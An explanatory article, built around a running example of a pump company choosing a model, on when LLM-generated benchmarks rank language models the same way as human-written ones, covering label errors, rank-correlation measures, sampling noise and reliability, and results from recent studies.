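# Generated benchmarks as a substitute for human-written ones: when do they rank language models the same way?

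## What does it mean for generated test data to stand in for human data?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test material with a scoring rule, used to compare computer systems on the same task. Benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually contain a few hundred to a few thousand questions with known answers. An item is one test question or document together with its label, the answer treated as correct. People used to write nearly all of this material, but language models can now produce it in minutes. A synthetic benchmark is a test set whose texts, questions or labels come from a language model, and the human benchmark is the human-written test set it would replace.

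Suppose a manufacturer of water pumps wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about its manuals, and has a panel of five language models to choose from. The staff could collect 200 questions from the support inbox, ask engineers to write the correct answers, and count how many each model gets right. Or they could have a sixth model, the writing model, produce 200 questions with answers from the manuals. Either way, the staff need a way to decide whether the reply "twice a year" matches the reference answer "every six months". Testers often leave that decision to another language model, the judge model.

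*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares this arrangement to an intelligence test, with the models as test takers and the items as questions. A score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions that link it to what the tester wants to know. The pump company wants to know how well each model will serve customers who have not written in yet.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. It is too crude for answers with several parts. Say a customer asks which parts of a pump need replacing every year, and the manual lists four. A model names five parts, and three of them are on the list. Its precision, the share of what it named that is correct, is 3/5 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the correct parts that it managed to name, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 combines the two:

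F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that named all 100 parts in the catalogue would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of about 0.08. Researchers also apply the formula to single words. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), for example, scores some answers by how many words they share with the label. Where items fall into categories, "macro-F1" is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

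### Why generate a test at all

The obvious reason to generate test data is cost, since engineers' time is more expensive than a model's. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, argue that people cannot practically build a benchmark for every domain that needs one. Some domains have no suitable test. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, searched all 1,451 task definitions in a release of the best-known benchmark collection for text-embedding models and found no library-cataloguing task. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) likewise gives the scarcity of expert-written content in some fields as a reason for generating items.

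Privacy is another reason to generate test data. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had health care and banking in mind, where rules can prevent testers from using any annotated customer data. But their method puts a few real examples in the prompt for the model that writes the test data, so someone must still be allowed to use those examples.

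Generated items can also be newer than a model's training data. This matters because a public benchmark may end up in the text from which later models learn, and a model that has seen the answers scores too high. Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025) released 7,368 documents with *YourBench*, a system that writes test questions from a user's own documents. All of them appeared after 1 March 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested. Bommarito considers this general defence weaker than it looks, because newness protects only against direct overlap. Newness also doesn't remove what a model has already learned about the subject. If the pump manuals have been on the web for ten years, all five candidates may have been trained on them, however new the questions are.

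### What the writing model may write

The smallest step toward generated data is to keep real texts and questions and have a model supply only the labels. The company would keep its 200 customer questions but use a model instead of the engineers to label them. The danger is that some labels may be wrong. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), a language model marked solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and its marks agreed with those of human annotators on 90.9% to 94.8% of the items, depending on the dataset.

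Wrong labels on 8% of the questions can leave a ranking unchanged or reverse it. Suppose model A answers 164 of the 200 questions correctly and model B answers 156, but the writing model has mislabeled 16 of them. If those 16 fell at random and neither model repeated the mistakes, both would lose about 8% of their points and A would stay ahead. But wrong labels tend to fall on hard questions, where the tested models also make mistakes. If A answered 14 of the 16 correctly, it loses 14 points and scores 150. If B answered only 4 correctly and made the same mistake as the writing model on the other 12, it loses 4 points, gains 12, and finishes ahead of A with 164.

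Models differ in how often they match wrong labels. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for mislabelled items in seven benchmarks by analysing the answers of 114 models. One leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land says this is consistent with the model having seen the benchmarks in training, or with its developers having tuned it too closely to them.

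A second option is to keep the real manuals and have the writing model compose both questions and answers. *YourBench* does this, as do Majurski and Matuszek. The writing model can see the relevant page and the models under test can't, so it can write questions that it might fail itself without the page. This makes the labels fairly reliable, and the main risk is that a question is unclear or that the page doesn't settle it. For *YourBench*, human raters judged some 2,000 generated questions against their source documents and found about 85% of them valid. The writing model with the highest validity, at 96%, produced a narrow range of questions, often routine ones, so a pump company could get 200 valid questions about torque settings and none about leaks.

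Valid questions can also be too easy. Gill and colleagues had a model write new questions for two reading tests that crowdworkers had written, one on negation (CondaQA) and one on quantities (DROP). People supplied the labels for the new questions, so the two versions differed mainly in who wrote the questions. Most models scored higher on the generated versions. The ranking also changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o came last of five models on the human questions, with 69.8%, and first on the generated ones, with 84.1%. The samples were small, however.

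The writing model may also produce the texts. Suppose the pump company wants to sort service reports by type of fault but may not use real ones, because they contain customers' names. Software picks a fault, say "seal failure", and the writing model writes a report about it. The label exists before the text does, which seems to remove the risk of a wrong answer key. Bommarito built SHELF this way, with 62,899 model-written documents whose labels come from Library of Congress vocabularies. However, the text tends to give the label away. In SHELF, 19.1% of documents contained the name of their own subject class within the first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. When Bommarito deleted the label words, average macro-F1 fell by 3.4 points on SHELF and by 1.2 on Gutenberg, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Telling one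 writing model to avoid topic words as labels cut their appearance from 82.2% to 4.4%. The instruction also reduced coverage of the assigned topics, by 11.7 points in a blind comparison over two writing models.

Finally, a model may write everything, including the manual pages, questions and answers. There is then no outside source to check the items against, and the whole set can be consistent but unlike the real task. It may also suit the models under test. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that tests of judge models often use model-written solutions, whose style and typical mistakes are already familiar to the judges. It compared these solutions with real students' work and found a substantial gap.

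### What counts as human data

"Human data" comes from very different sources. Much of it comes from crowdworkers, whom researchers pay to write questions about given passages. Other sets use queries that people typed because they wanted an answer. Chroma, a company that makes a search database, compared generated queries with real ones that users had put to the documentation assistant of the software firm Weights and Biases. *Generative Benchmarking*, the project's page, explains that such users write vaguer queries that repeat fewer keywords from the documents, such as "artifact versioning not working". Experts produce a third kind, such as specialists' examination questions or library cataloguers' subject headings.

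For the pump company, the inbox is the best of these because it holds the questions the assistant will have to answer. A benchmark of crowdworkers' questions about pump manuals would also be human-written, but it could rank the five models differently from the inbox. Some human benchmarks have also been altered by a model. Majurski and Matuszek used a model to reword most of their human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and to add wrong options for the multiple-choice format.

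All of these sources contain errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected samples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found problems with up to 30% of the examples in three reading-comprehension sets. Many of those questions have correct answers that the dataset doesn't list. Others make no sense. For example, a crowdworker who needed an unanswerable question changed one word of an existing one and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

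Questions written by experts also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of them as written, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the clean-up. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, of 99 physics questions checked from the same exam, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

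Two experts can also disagree without either being wrong. In a comparison of 465,187 library records that Bommarito cites, cataloguers at different institutions shared at least a main heading for 93.3% of the works, but gave identical sets of headings to only 39.4%. Human benchmarks are therefore noisy too, and if a synthetic benchmark orders the models differently, either benchmark may be at fault. When Gill and colleagues asked researchers to judge CondaQA questions without knowing who had written them, the researchers accepted 64.5% of the generated questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones.

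### Predicting scores and preserving order

Someone who offers a synthetic benchmark as a replacement for a human-written one can claim that it predicts absolute scores, so that a model that gets 82% on it would get about 82% on the human benchmark. They can also claim that it ranks the models in the panel in the same order. Maheshwari and colleagues call these absolute and relative performance. The invented figures below show how one claim can be true and the other false for the pump company.

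| Model | Human benchmark | Synthetic benchmark X | Synthetic benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| 2 | 79 | 93 | 81 |
| 3 | 75 | 90 | 76 |
| 4 | 70 | 86 | 68 |
| 5 | 64 | 81 | 65 |

Scores on generated Benchmark X are on average 15 points higher than on its human-written counterpart, but the models rank in exactly the same order. On Benchmark Y, the scores are off by less than 2 points on average, but a different model ranks first than on the human-written version.

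A little algebra explains it. Write h for a model's score on the human benchmark and s for its score on the synthetic one, and split the difference into a shift b that all models share and a remainder d that is particular to model i:

s(i) = h(i) + b + d(i)

When we compare two models, b cancels. A model i that leads model j on the human benchmark keeps its lead on the generated one as long as h(i) − h(j) is larger than d(j) − d(i). Items that are too easy for every model therefore don't change the order, unless the scores crowd together near 100%. The order reverses when the generated test favours the weaker model by more than the real gap between the two. For example, model 1's real lead over model 2 is 3 points, but Benchmark Y favours model 2 by 5, so it ranks model 2 first.

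Claiming that generated and human-written benchmarks rank models in the same order is weaker than claiming that they give the same scores. Identical scores would guarantee the same order, but the order can also match when the scores differ. If the scores match only roughly, the same order is guaranteed only for models whose scores are far apart.

Generated tests can rank models almost correctly despite large errors in their scores, and can rank them poorly even when the scores are fairly close. Maheshwari and colleagues found both patterns when they tested six models in 2024. They reported the mean squared gap between real and synthetic scores, along with Spearman's rho, a measure of rank agreement that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. When GPT-4o wrote pairs of tweets for a text-similarity test, the squared gap reached 0.12, a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale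 that ends at 1, but rho was 0.94. When GPT-4o-mini wrote political texts for a test of finding names, the typical error was only about 0.1 on one of the scores, but rho was 0.09. Single values of rho are unreliable with only six models, but a small gap in scores clearly did not guarantee the right order.

Human-made benchmarks have a longer record. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changes in the test data affected rankings less than absolute performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the case of ImageNet, an image classification test. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept the same ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a claim about rankings is more modest and better supported than one about scores. This makes it plausible that rankings would also survive a change from human to generated items, but ImageNet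 cannot settle the matter because people collected the pictures both times. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), however, reports that five models ranked in substantially different orders on human and generated questions.

If the pump company has already decided to install one of the five models, a correct ranking is enough, and strictly it only needs the best model to be ranked first. If the company has a minimum standard, the scores matter too. Suppose it will only deploy an assistant that answers at least 90% of customers' questions correctly. Three of the five models meet that standard on benchmark X, but none does on the human benchmark.

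## How is agreement between two rankings measured, and how much is enough?

Suppose the pump company replaces one of its five candidates with a very small model that runs on a phone. It then tests all five models on 100 questions from the inbox and 100 generated ones. The invented scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Human benchmark | Synthetic benchmark | Human rank | Synthetic rank |
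|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 84 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 82 | 88 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 78 | 86 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 31 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. As before, h and s are a model's human and synthetic scores. Their averages across the panel, h̄ and s̄, are 71 and 76.

r = Σ(h − h̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²] = 1800 / √(2020 × 1640) = 0.99

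This number makes the generated questions look like an almost perfect substitute largely because of one model. Model E scores far below average on both benchmarks, so it alone accounts for 1,440 of the 1,800 in the numerator.

Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks. If there are no ties it simplifies to a formula in g, the gap between a model's two ranks, and n, the number of models:

rho = 1 − 6Σg² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 60/120 = 0.50

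Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of models. Five models form ten pairs. The two benchmarks order seven pairs the same way and reverse three (A and B, A and D, C and D).

tau = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.40

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 70%. It carries the same information as tau, since the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − tau)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out. A tau of 0.80 means that 90% of the pairs are in the right order. Ties need a separate rule. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out pairs that tie on the reference benchmark and counts a tie on the generated one as a mistake. Tau-b, a variant of Kendall's tau, adjusts for ties in both rankings.

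Model E raises rho and tau much less than it raises r, but it still affects them, because four of the seven agreeing pairs consist of E and a better model. Without E, all three coefficients are exactly 0, so the generated questions contain no information about the order of A, B, C and D.

None of these measures takes into account that the company will install only one model, so that a mistake at the top matters more than one at the bottom. Top-weighted measures do. Search researchers often use AP correlation, which goes down the synthetic ranking from second place and checks each model against those above it:

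AP correlation = [2/(n − 1)] × Σ a(i)/(i − 1) − 1

Here a(i) is the number of models above position i that also beat the model at position i on the human benchmark, and the sum runs from i = 2 to n. AP correlation for the table is 0.33. A simpler case shows the weighting more clearly. If a synthetic benchmark ranks five models correctly except for swapping the bottom two, tau is 0.80 and AP correlation is 0.88. If it swaps the top two instead, tau is still 0.80, but AP correlation drops to 0.50.

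### How many models a comparison needs

Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking. The chance falls to 1 in 120 with five models and 1 in 720 with six.

By the usual significance test, a rho is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Four models can never pass, because the perfect order and its exact reverse make up 2 of the 24 possible orders, or 8%. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, five models pass only with a rho of 1, six need at least 0.886, and ten need at least 0.648. Two rankings of six models can differ by two separate swaps of neighbours and still pass, but if a single model moves two places, rho falls to 0.829 and the result fails.

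That is a demanding standard for the six-model panel of Maheshwari and colleagues. They described rank agreement on text similarity as high for every writing model, yet only 6 of their 24 values of rho for that task reach 0.886. All 24 are positive, which suggests some agreement, but they come from the same six models and the same two human datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent results. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) is more cautious with its panel of five, reporting taus between 0.00 and 0.60 against four other benchmarks and calling them descriptive rather than significant. With five models, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.20.

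For larger panels the test becomes too easy. With 20 models a rho of 0.45 is enough, according to a University of Washington table, although such a value typically goes with about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Passing means only that the two rankings are related. Estimating how closely they are related takes many more models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark in the study, so that each correlation would have a standard error below about 0.1. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate.)

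Few testers can run 100 models, but they can report more than one coefficient. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compares a benchmark's ranking of 12 models with their ranking by how well they forecast real changes at companies, and reports a rho of 0.92. Agreement this strong almost never arose when the real-change scores were shuffled 10,000 times (p = 0.0002). However, leaving out two changes at US banks lowered rho to 0.73, which means that much of the apparent precision depended on those two cases.

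The same study compared its benchmark with a ranking of the models by price per output token. The benchmark identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, and the price ranking did so in 67%. This comparison is useful for any synthetic benchmark. If the pump company's generated questions order two thirds of the pairs correctly, ranking the models by price might have worked as well.

### Why unequal panels agree so easily

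When a panel runs from a phone-sized model to the best available, most real gaps between models are too large for the quirks of generated items to reverse, so almost any sensible test will rank most pairs correctly. But the company has to choose among A, B, C and D, since it was never going to install model E.

The best-known study of this effect, *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), analysed more than 40 existing benchmarks, with results up to January 2024. It computed tau for sets of models drawn at random and for sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in third to seventh place. The benchmarks agreed less on neighbours, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller. Tau also varied with the quality of the models. It was just below 0.5 among the weakest, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 among the strongest, and the benchmarks almost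 never agreed on the top three.

Ranking close rivals in the wrong order may do little harm. In the table, the synthetic benchmark would lead the company to install B, which scores 2 points lower than A on customers' questions. If the benchmark had ranked E first, the loss would have been 53 points. So for a buyer, it makes sense to report the correlation together with the human score of the model that the synthetic benchmark ranks first. These errors matter more to researchers who want to know whether a new version improves on the last one, because they are trying to measure small gaps.

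Agreement may also be limited to the models whose scores were used to build the test. *EvalBuilder* had language models write small, cheap tests to reproduce the rankings of expensive programming benchmarks. The language models were given the reference scores of seven models but not those of three others. One of the human references was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks screened by people. The test that DeepSeek-V4-Pro built for it correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among the seven visible models, but only 14% of the pairs that included a hidden one. Tests with accurate scores could also rank models incorrectly. Among the tests that Zhu and colleagues examined, the one with the smallest average error, 3 points, correctly ordered only 43% of all pairs, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

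### What chance does to the scores

Both benchmarks contain a limited number of items, and another 100 questions from the same inbox would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

At 70% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points in each direction. The four serious candidates in the table are 2 points apart.

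Comparing two models on the same items makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because both tend to fail on the hard items and this shared variation cancels. Without that cancellation, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with shared items, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. At 70% accuracy, a lead of 2 points therefore needs roughly 2,000 items to be distinguishable from chance.

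Part of the noise comes from the models, which may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Wang found that this part is usually larger than the part due to the choice of questions. Testers can reduce it by asking every question several times and averaging the results, though this doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be told apart if one ignores that they answered the same questions, and by 8 points if one takes this into account. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

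The simple formula can also underestimate the standard error, because it assumes that items are independent, and questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. For DROP, a reading test on quantities, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Generated benchmarks risk the same problem when a model writes ten questions from each manual page. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, add that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple formula predicts, especially when models work as agents. Many benchmark studies don't use even the simple formula. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found statistical tests in only 16% of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed.

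### How noise limits agreement

Noise in either benchmark pulls the correlation between them towards zero. How far depends on their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models:

reliability = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the models' real accuracies and N is the average squared standard error. Suppose the human scores in the table were the models' real accuracies. With 100 items, V is 404 for the whole panel and N is about 17, which gives a reliability of 0.96. For A to D alone, V is 5 and N is about 15, so reliability falls to 0.25. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the models share their items. A 100-question test would therefore easily identify the phone-sized model but would be a poor way to choose among the others.

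*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gave each of 40 judge models a score in degrees. On one dataset, the judges' scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6 degrees, while the uncertainty interval for a single judge was 6.3 degrees wide. When the items were split into random halves, the order of the judges in one half had no relation to their order in the other. Where the judges differed more, agreement between the halves was 0.74 to 0.97.

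Splitting the items in this way is also the standard method of estimating reliability. Each half is a shorter and noisier test than the whole, so researchers convert the correlation between halves, r, into an estimate for the full length, 2r/(1 + r). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this conversion and then states how noise weakens a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first benchmark × reliability of the second)

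If two benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the square root of their product is about 0.75. That is the highest correlation we can expect between them, even if they would rank the panel identically with unlimited items. An observed correlation of 0.70 is therefore close to the limit, but between two very reliable benchmarks it would point to a real difference in what they measure.

The formula can be reversed to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this correction requires independent errors and is exact for Pearson's r but only approximate for rank correlations. Independence is doubtful if the same judge model marks the answers on both the human-written and the synthetic benchmark, because any bias toward one candidate's style raises that candidate's score on both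 and inflates the agreement between them.

Even when the conditions hold, the correction is unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) corrected the correlation between two scores for training images and obtained values outside the possible range in 70 of 100 image classes. That paper recommends correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their uncertainty range, which keeps the correction small. For the panels of five or six models common in this field, reporting the reliabilities next to the uncorrected value seems safer.

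### Choosing a yardstick

Researchers have often used a fixed threshold to decide whether two benchmarks agree enough. Perlitz and colleagues cite one study that required 0.8 for both score and rank correlations and another that required 0.7 for rank correlations. But the same threshold is stricter for Kendall's tau than for Pearson's r. Across the pairs of benchmarks that Perlitz and colleagues compared, r was roughly 0.86 × tau + 0.21, so a pair with a tau of 0.70 would typically have an r of about 0.81, and would fail a threshold of 0.8 on tau but pass it on r.

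The choice of reference matters as much. Perlitz and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, with two reasonable references. Its tau was 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a judge model scores. The choice of models could also change the conclusion, since tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included.

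They made four recommendations, which their software package BenchBench carries out:

- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rate.
- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality.
- Report agreement for narrower groups as well, for example sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
- Replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. A new benchmark agrees with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average that other benchmarks reach with the same reference.

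Together, the combined reference, the model selection and a consistent choice of measure cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily correct. The comparative threshold is also lenient. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about five benchmarks in six will pass, however poor the general level of agreement. A combined reference suits someone who wants a general measure of quality, but the pump company wants a substitute for its own inbox, and averaging the inbox with four public benchmarks would make the reference less specific to its needs.

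Newer work has confirmed that established benchmarks agree only moderately. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks in three fields, and each benchmark's average tau with the others in its field was between 0.52 and 0.79. The models ranged in size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which should have made agreement easy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks, and ten of them moved at least four places between one benchmark and another. This was partly because the judges' scores spanned only 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a small difference in score on MT-Bench could shift a judge several places.

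Agreement between established benchmarks provides a baseline for judging a synthetic one, but a low baseline can make a bad synthetic benchmark look acceptable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found two cybersecurity benchmarks whose rankings of the same ten models had a tau-b of only 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks differed in how they extracted answers, which alternative names they accepted and how they scored responses. A synthetic benchmark that reached 0.30 would look as good as an established one by this comparison, even though the established ones disagree partly for reasons unrelated to their questions.

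The fairest comparison is with the agreement between two human benchmarks that differ as little as possible. To measure it, the pump company could take another 100 questions from the inbox, have the engineers answer them, and score the same models by the same rules. Suppose the generated set agrees with the first human set at a tau of 0.55. The company loses little by generating questions if the two human sets agree at 0.60, but 0.55 is a poor result if they agree at 0.90. Bommarito measured human-to-human agreement of this general kind for SHELF.

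If a second set is too expensive, testers can split the one they have and compare the rankings from each half. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings from random halves agreed with a rho of 0.943 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and 0.985 for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A synthetic replacement for benchmarks this stable clearly loses information if its rho with the original is 0.75. However, halves of one set share writers and labelling habits, so they probably agree better than two sets written by different people.

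*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applied the split to people's survey answers. It ranked questions rather than models, but the logic is the same. When the questions were ranked by average answer, random halves of the respondents agreed at 0.98, while a language model's predictions reached only 0.71. For differences by political ideology, the human halves agreed at only 0.35, while one fine-tuned model agreed with half of the respondents at 0.47.

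This is possible because the model's prediction has no sampling noise, while each half of the respondents does. The same can happen with benchmarks. If two human sets each have a reliability of 0.5 and measure the same thing, they will correlate at about 0.50, but a synthetic benchmark with the same underlying order and very many items could correlate with either set at √0.5, or about 0.71. A company that compared 100 human questions with 10,000 generated ones might conclude that the generated questions agreed with its customers better than other customers' questions did. Comparing samples of equal size would avoid this error.

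## How closely do recent generated benchmarks reproduce human rankings?

Some recent generated benchmarks rank models almost exactly as human-written ones do, while others match the human rankings little better than chance. The close matches mostly involve questions with short, fixed answers or documents with a single subject label. The poor matches are tests that language models wrote to replace long programming tasks.

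### Questions written from documents

Majurski and Matuszek developed a method for someone in the pump company's position, who has documents but no test. Like *YourBench*, it starts from the documents themselves. It has four steps:

1. Software converts the document to plain text and splits it into its sections, so that the questions don't all come from the same few pages.
2. The writing model reads a section and lists the topics that an examiner could ask an expert about.
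3. For each topic, the writing model produces one difficult question, the correct answer and a justification of that answer. The justification isn't part of the test. It is there to make wrong answers less likely.
4. The models under test answer without seeing the document. In multiple-choice form they pick one of four options. In open-ended form a judge model compares their reply with the reference answer.

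For example, Llama-3.3-70B generated a question from a paragraph about French victories in the 1750s: "In which year did French ships successfully defend the fortress of Louisbourg?" The answer choices were the years 1755 to 1758.

To compare such questions with human ones, Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. The passages included encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts, stories and parts of a computer-security textbook. Thirteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4.1, answered both the human and the generated questions. Each of the 13 also wrote a set of questions, and an "ensemble" test mixed questions from five of them. The table gives rho between the human and generated rankings for some of the question-writing models.

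| Writing model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The paper's abstract gives the ensemble's correlation of 0.91 in one question format but not its 0.61 in the other. Majurski and Matuszek write that the format changes none of their findings, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.30. With 13 models, rho must be at least about 0.56 to pass the usual significance test. Three of the 13 question-writing models fall below that with multiple-choice questions, and nine do with open-ended ones.

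A stronger writing model doesn't reliably produce a better ranking. GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on multiple choice, and the best writing model for one format was not the best for the other. A company with no human benchmark therefore can't tell which writing model will work best. The 0.92 for Llama-4-Maverick is the best of 13 attempts, chosen after the human ranking was known, so the ensemble's 0.91 is a fairer guide to what a tester could expect.

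These rankings are also based on each model's average across all 12 datasets. A company with one set of manuals would have fewer questions and only one kind of text, so it would probably see lower agreement.

Generated tests can agree with each other much more closely than with human-written ones. Majurski and Matuszek also generated questions from a review of robotic prosthetic hands and from a survey of benchmark contamination. The two open-ended tests ranked the models almost identically, with a rho of 0.97, although the documents are unrelated. They attribute this to overall differences in ability between the models. But the open-ended ensemble reached only 0.61 against human questions about the same passages. So if the pump company found that two generated tests agreed, it would have learned little about whether either one ranks models the way the questions in its inbox would.

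### Questions that are too easy

GPT-4.1-mini wrote such easy multiple-choice questions that every model scored close to 100%. This ceiling effect makes it hard to tell which models are better. If five models score between 97% and 99% on 200 questions, four questions separate the best from the worst, and a couple of ambiguous questions can change the ranking.

For GPT-4.1-mini's questions, Pearson's r between human and generated scores was 0.28, compared with 0.74 for the ensemble. Rho was less affected, at 0.75. One likely reason is that r compares scores on each dataset separately, while rho uses averages over all 12 datasets. Averaging makes small differences between models easier to detect, and the same ranking could easily have been lost on a single dataset.

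Majurski and Matuszek suspect that long questions are the cause. They instructed the writing models to include everything a reader needs to understand the question without the passage, and some models included too much. Two questions about antibiotics in livestock, written from the same passage, show how the extra text can give away the answer. GPT-4.1-mini's question includes the premise that overuse of antibiotics speeds up bacterial resistance, and the task is to choose how. Only one of the four options fits that premise. Two others contradict it by having antibiotic use or restraint prevent resistance from developing, and in the last, livestock don't matter at all. A model can therefore pick the right option by reading the question carefully. Llama-4-Maverick's question is about 40% shorter, and all four of its options fit the premise but name different biological mechanisms, so a model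 has to know which one is correct.

Across the models used to write questions, longer questions were associated with higher scores than the human-written questions produced, but longer answer options were not. This is only a correlation, and GPT-4.1-mini accounts for the most extreme values. The proposed explanation is plausible, though. A more detailed question may give a model more to match against text it memorized in training. Majurski and Matuszek report that smaller models especially benefited from the added detail. If so, long questions favour weaker models and can change the ranking as well as raise scores overall.

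Harder questions should therefore improve agreement, and *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that they do. Its system, BenchMaker, writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of the ability to be tested, without source documents. The model that writes the questions also answers each one several times, and the share of its answers that disagree with the label is the question's estimated difficulty. BenchMaker then shows the model its hardest questions so far and prompts it to write a harder one.

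Yuan and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and compared the results with MATH, a human-written set of competition problems, on a panel of 12 models. Asking GPT-4o mini for questions, with nothing else added, gave a Pearson's r of 0.69. Making the questions more varied and the labels more accurate raised it to 0.84. Making the questions harder then raised it to 0.94, even though the estimated accuracy of the labels fell by about 9%. On this test, a modest increase in wrong labels reduced the correlation less than easy questions did.

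The complete system reached an r of 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, a human-written multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 0.96 with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Averaged over the three benchmarks, rho was also 0.97. These correlations are among the highest in this group of studies, which is surprising because the method has no source text to check the answers against. One possible reason is that the writing model was trained on material from the benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues point out that their descriptions never mention MMLU-Pro, but GPT-4o mini could still have learned from MMLU-Pro questions in training.

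They also checked 80 questions by hand and found six faulty ones, or 7.5%. They argue that such errors need not affect the ranking. If a share K of the items is faulty and two models have the same accuracy on those items, the real gap between the models is

real gap = observed gap / (1 − K)

If two models do equally well on the faulty items, those items shrink the gap between their scores but never reverse it. The standard error shrinks in the same proportion, so the statistical evidence for the order stays the same. The order can change when one model does better on the faulty items, as in the earlier example of 16 mislabelled pump questions, where one model repeated the writing model's mistakes on 12 of them and overtook a better model.

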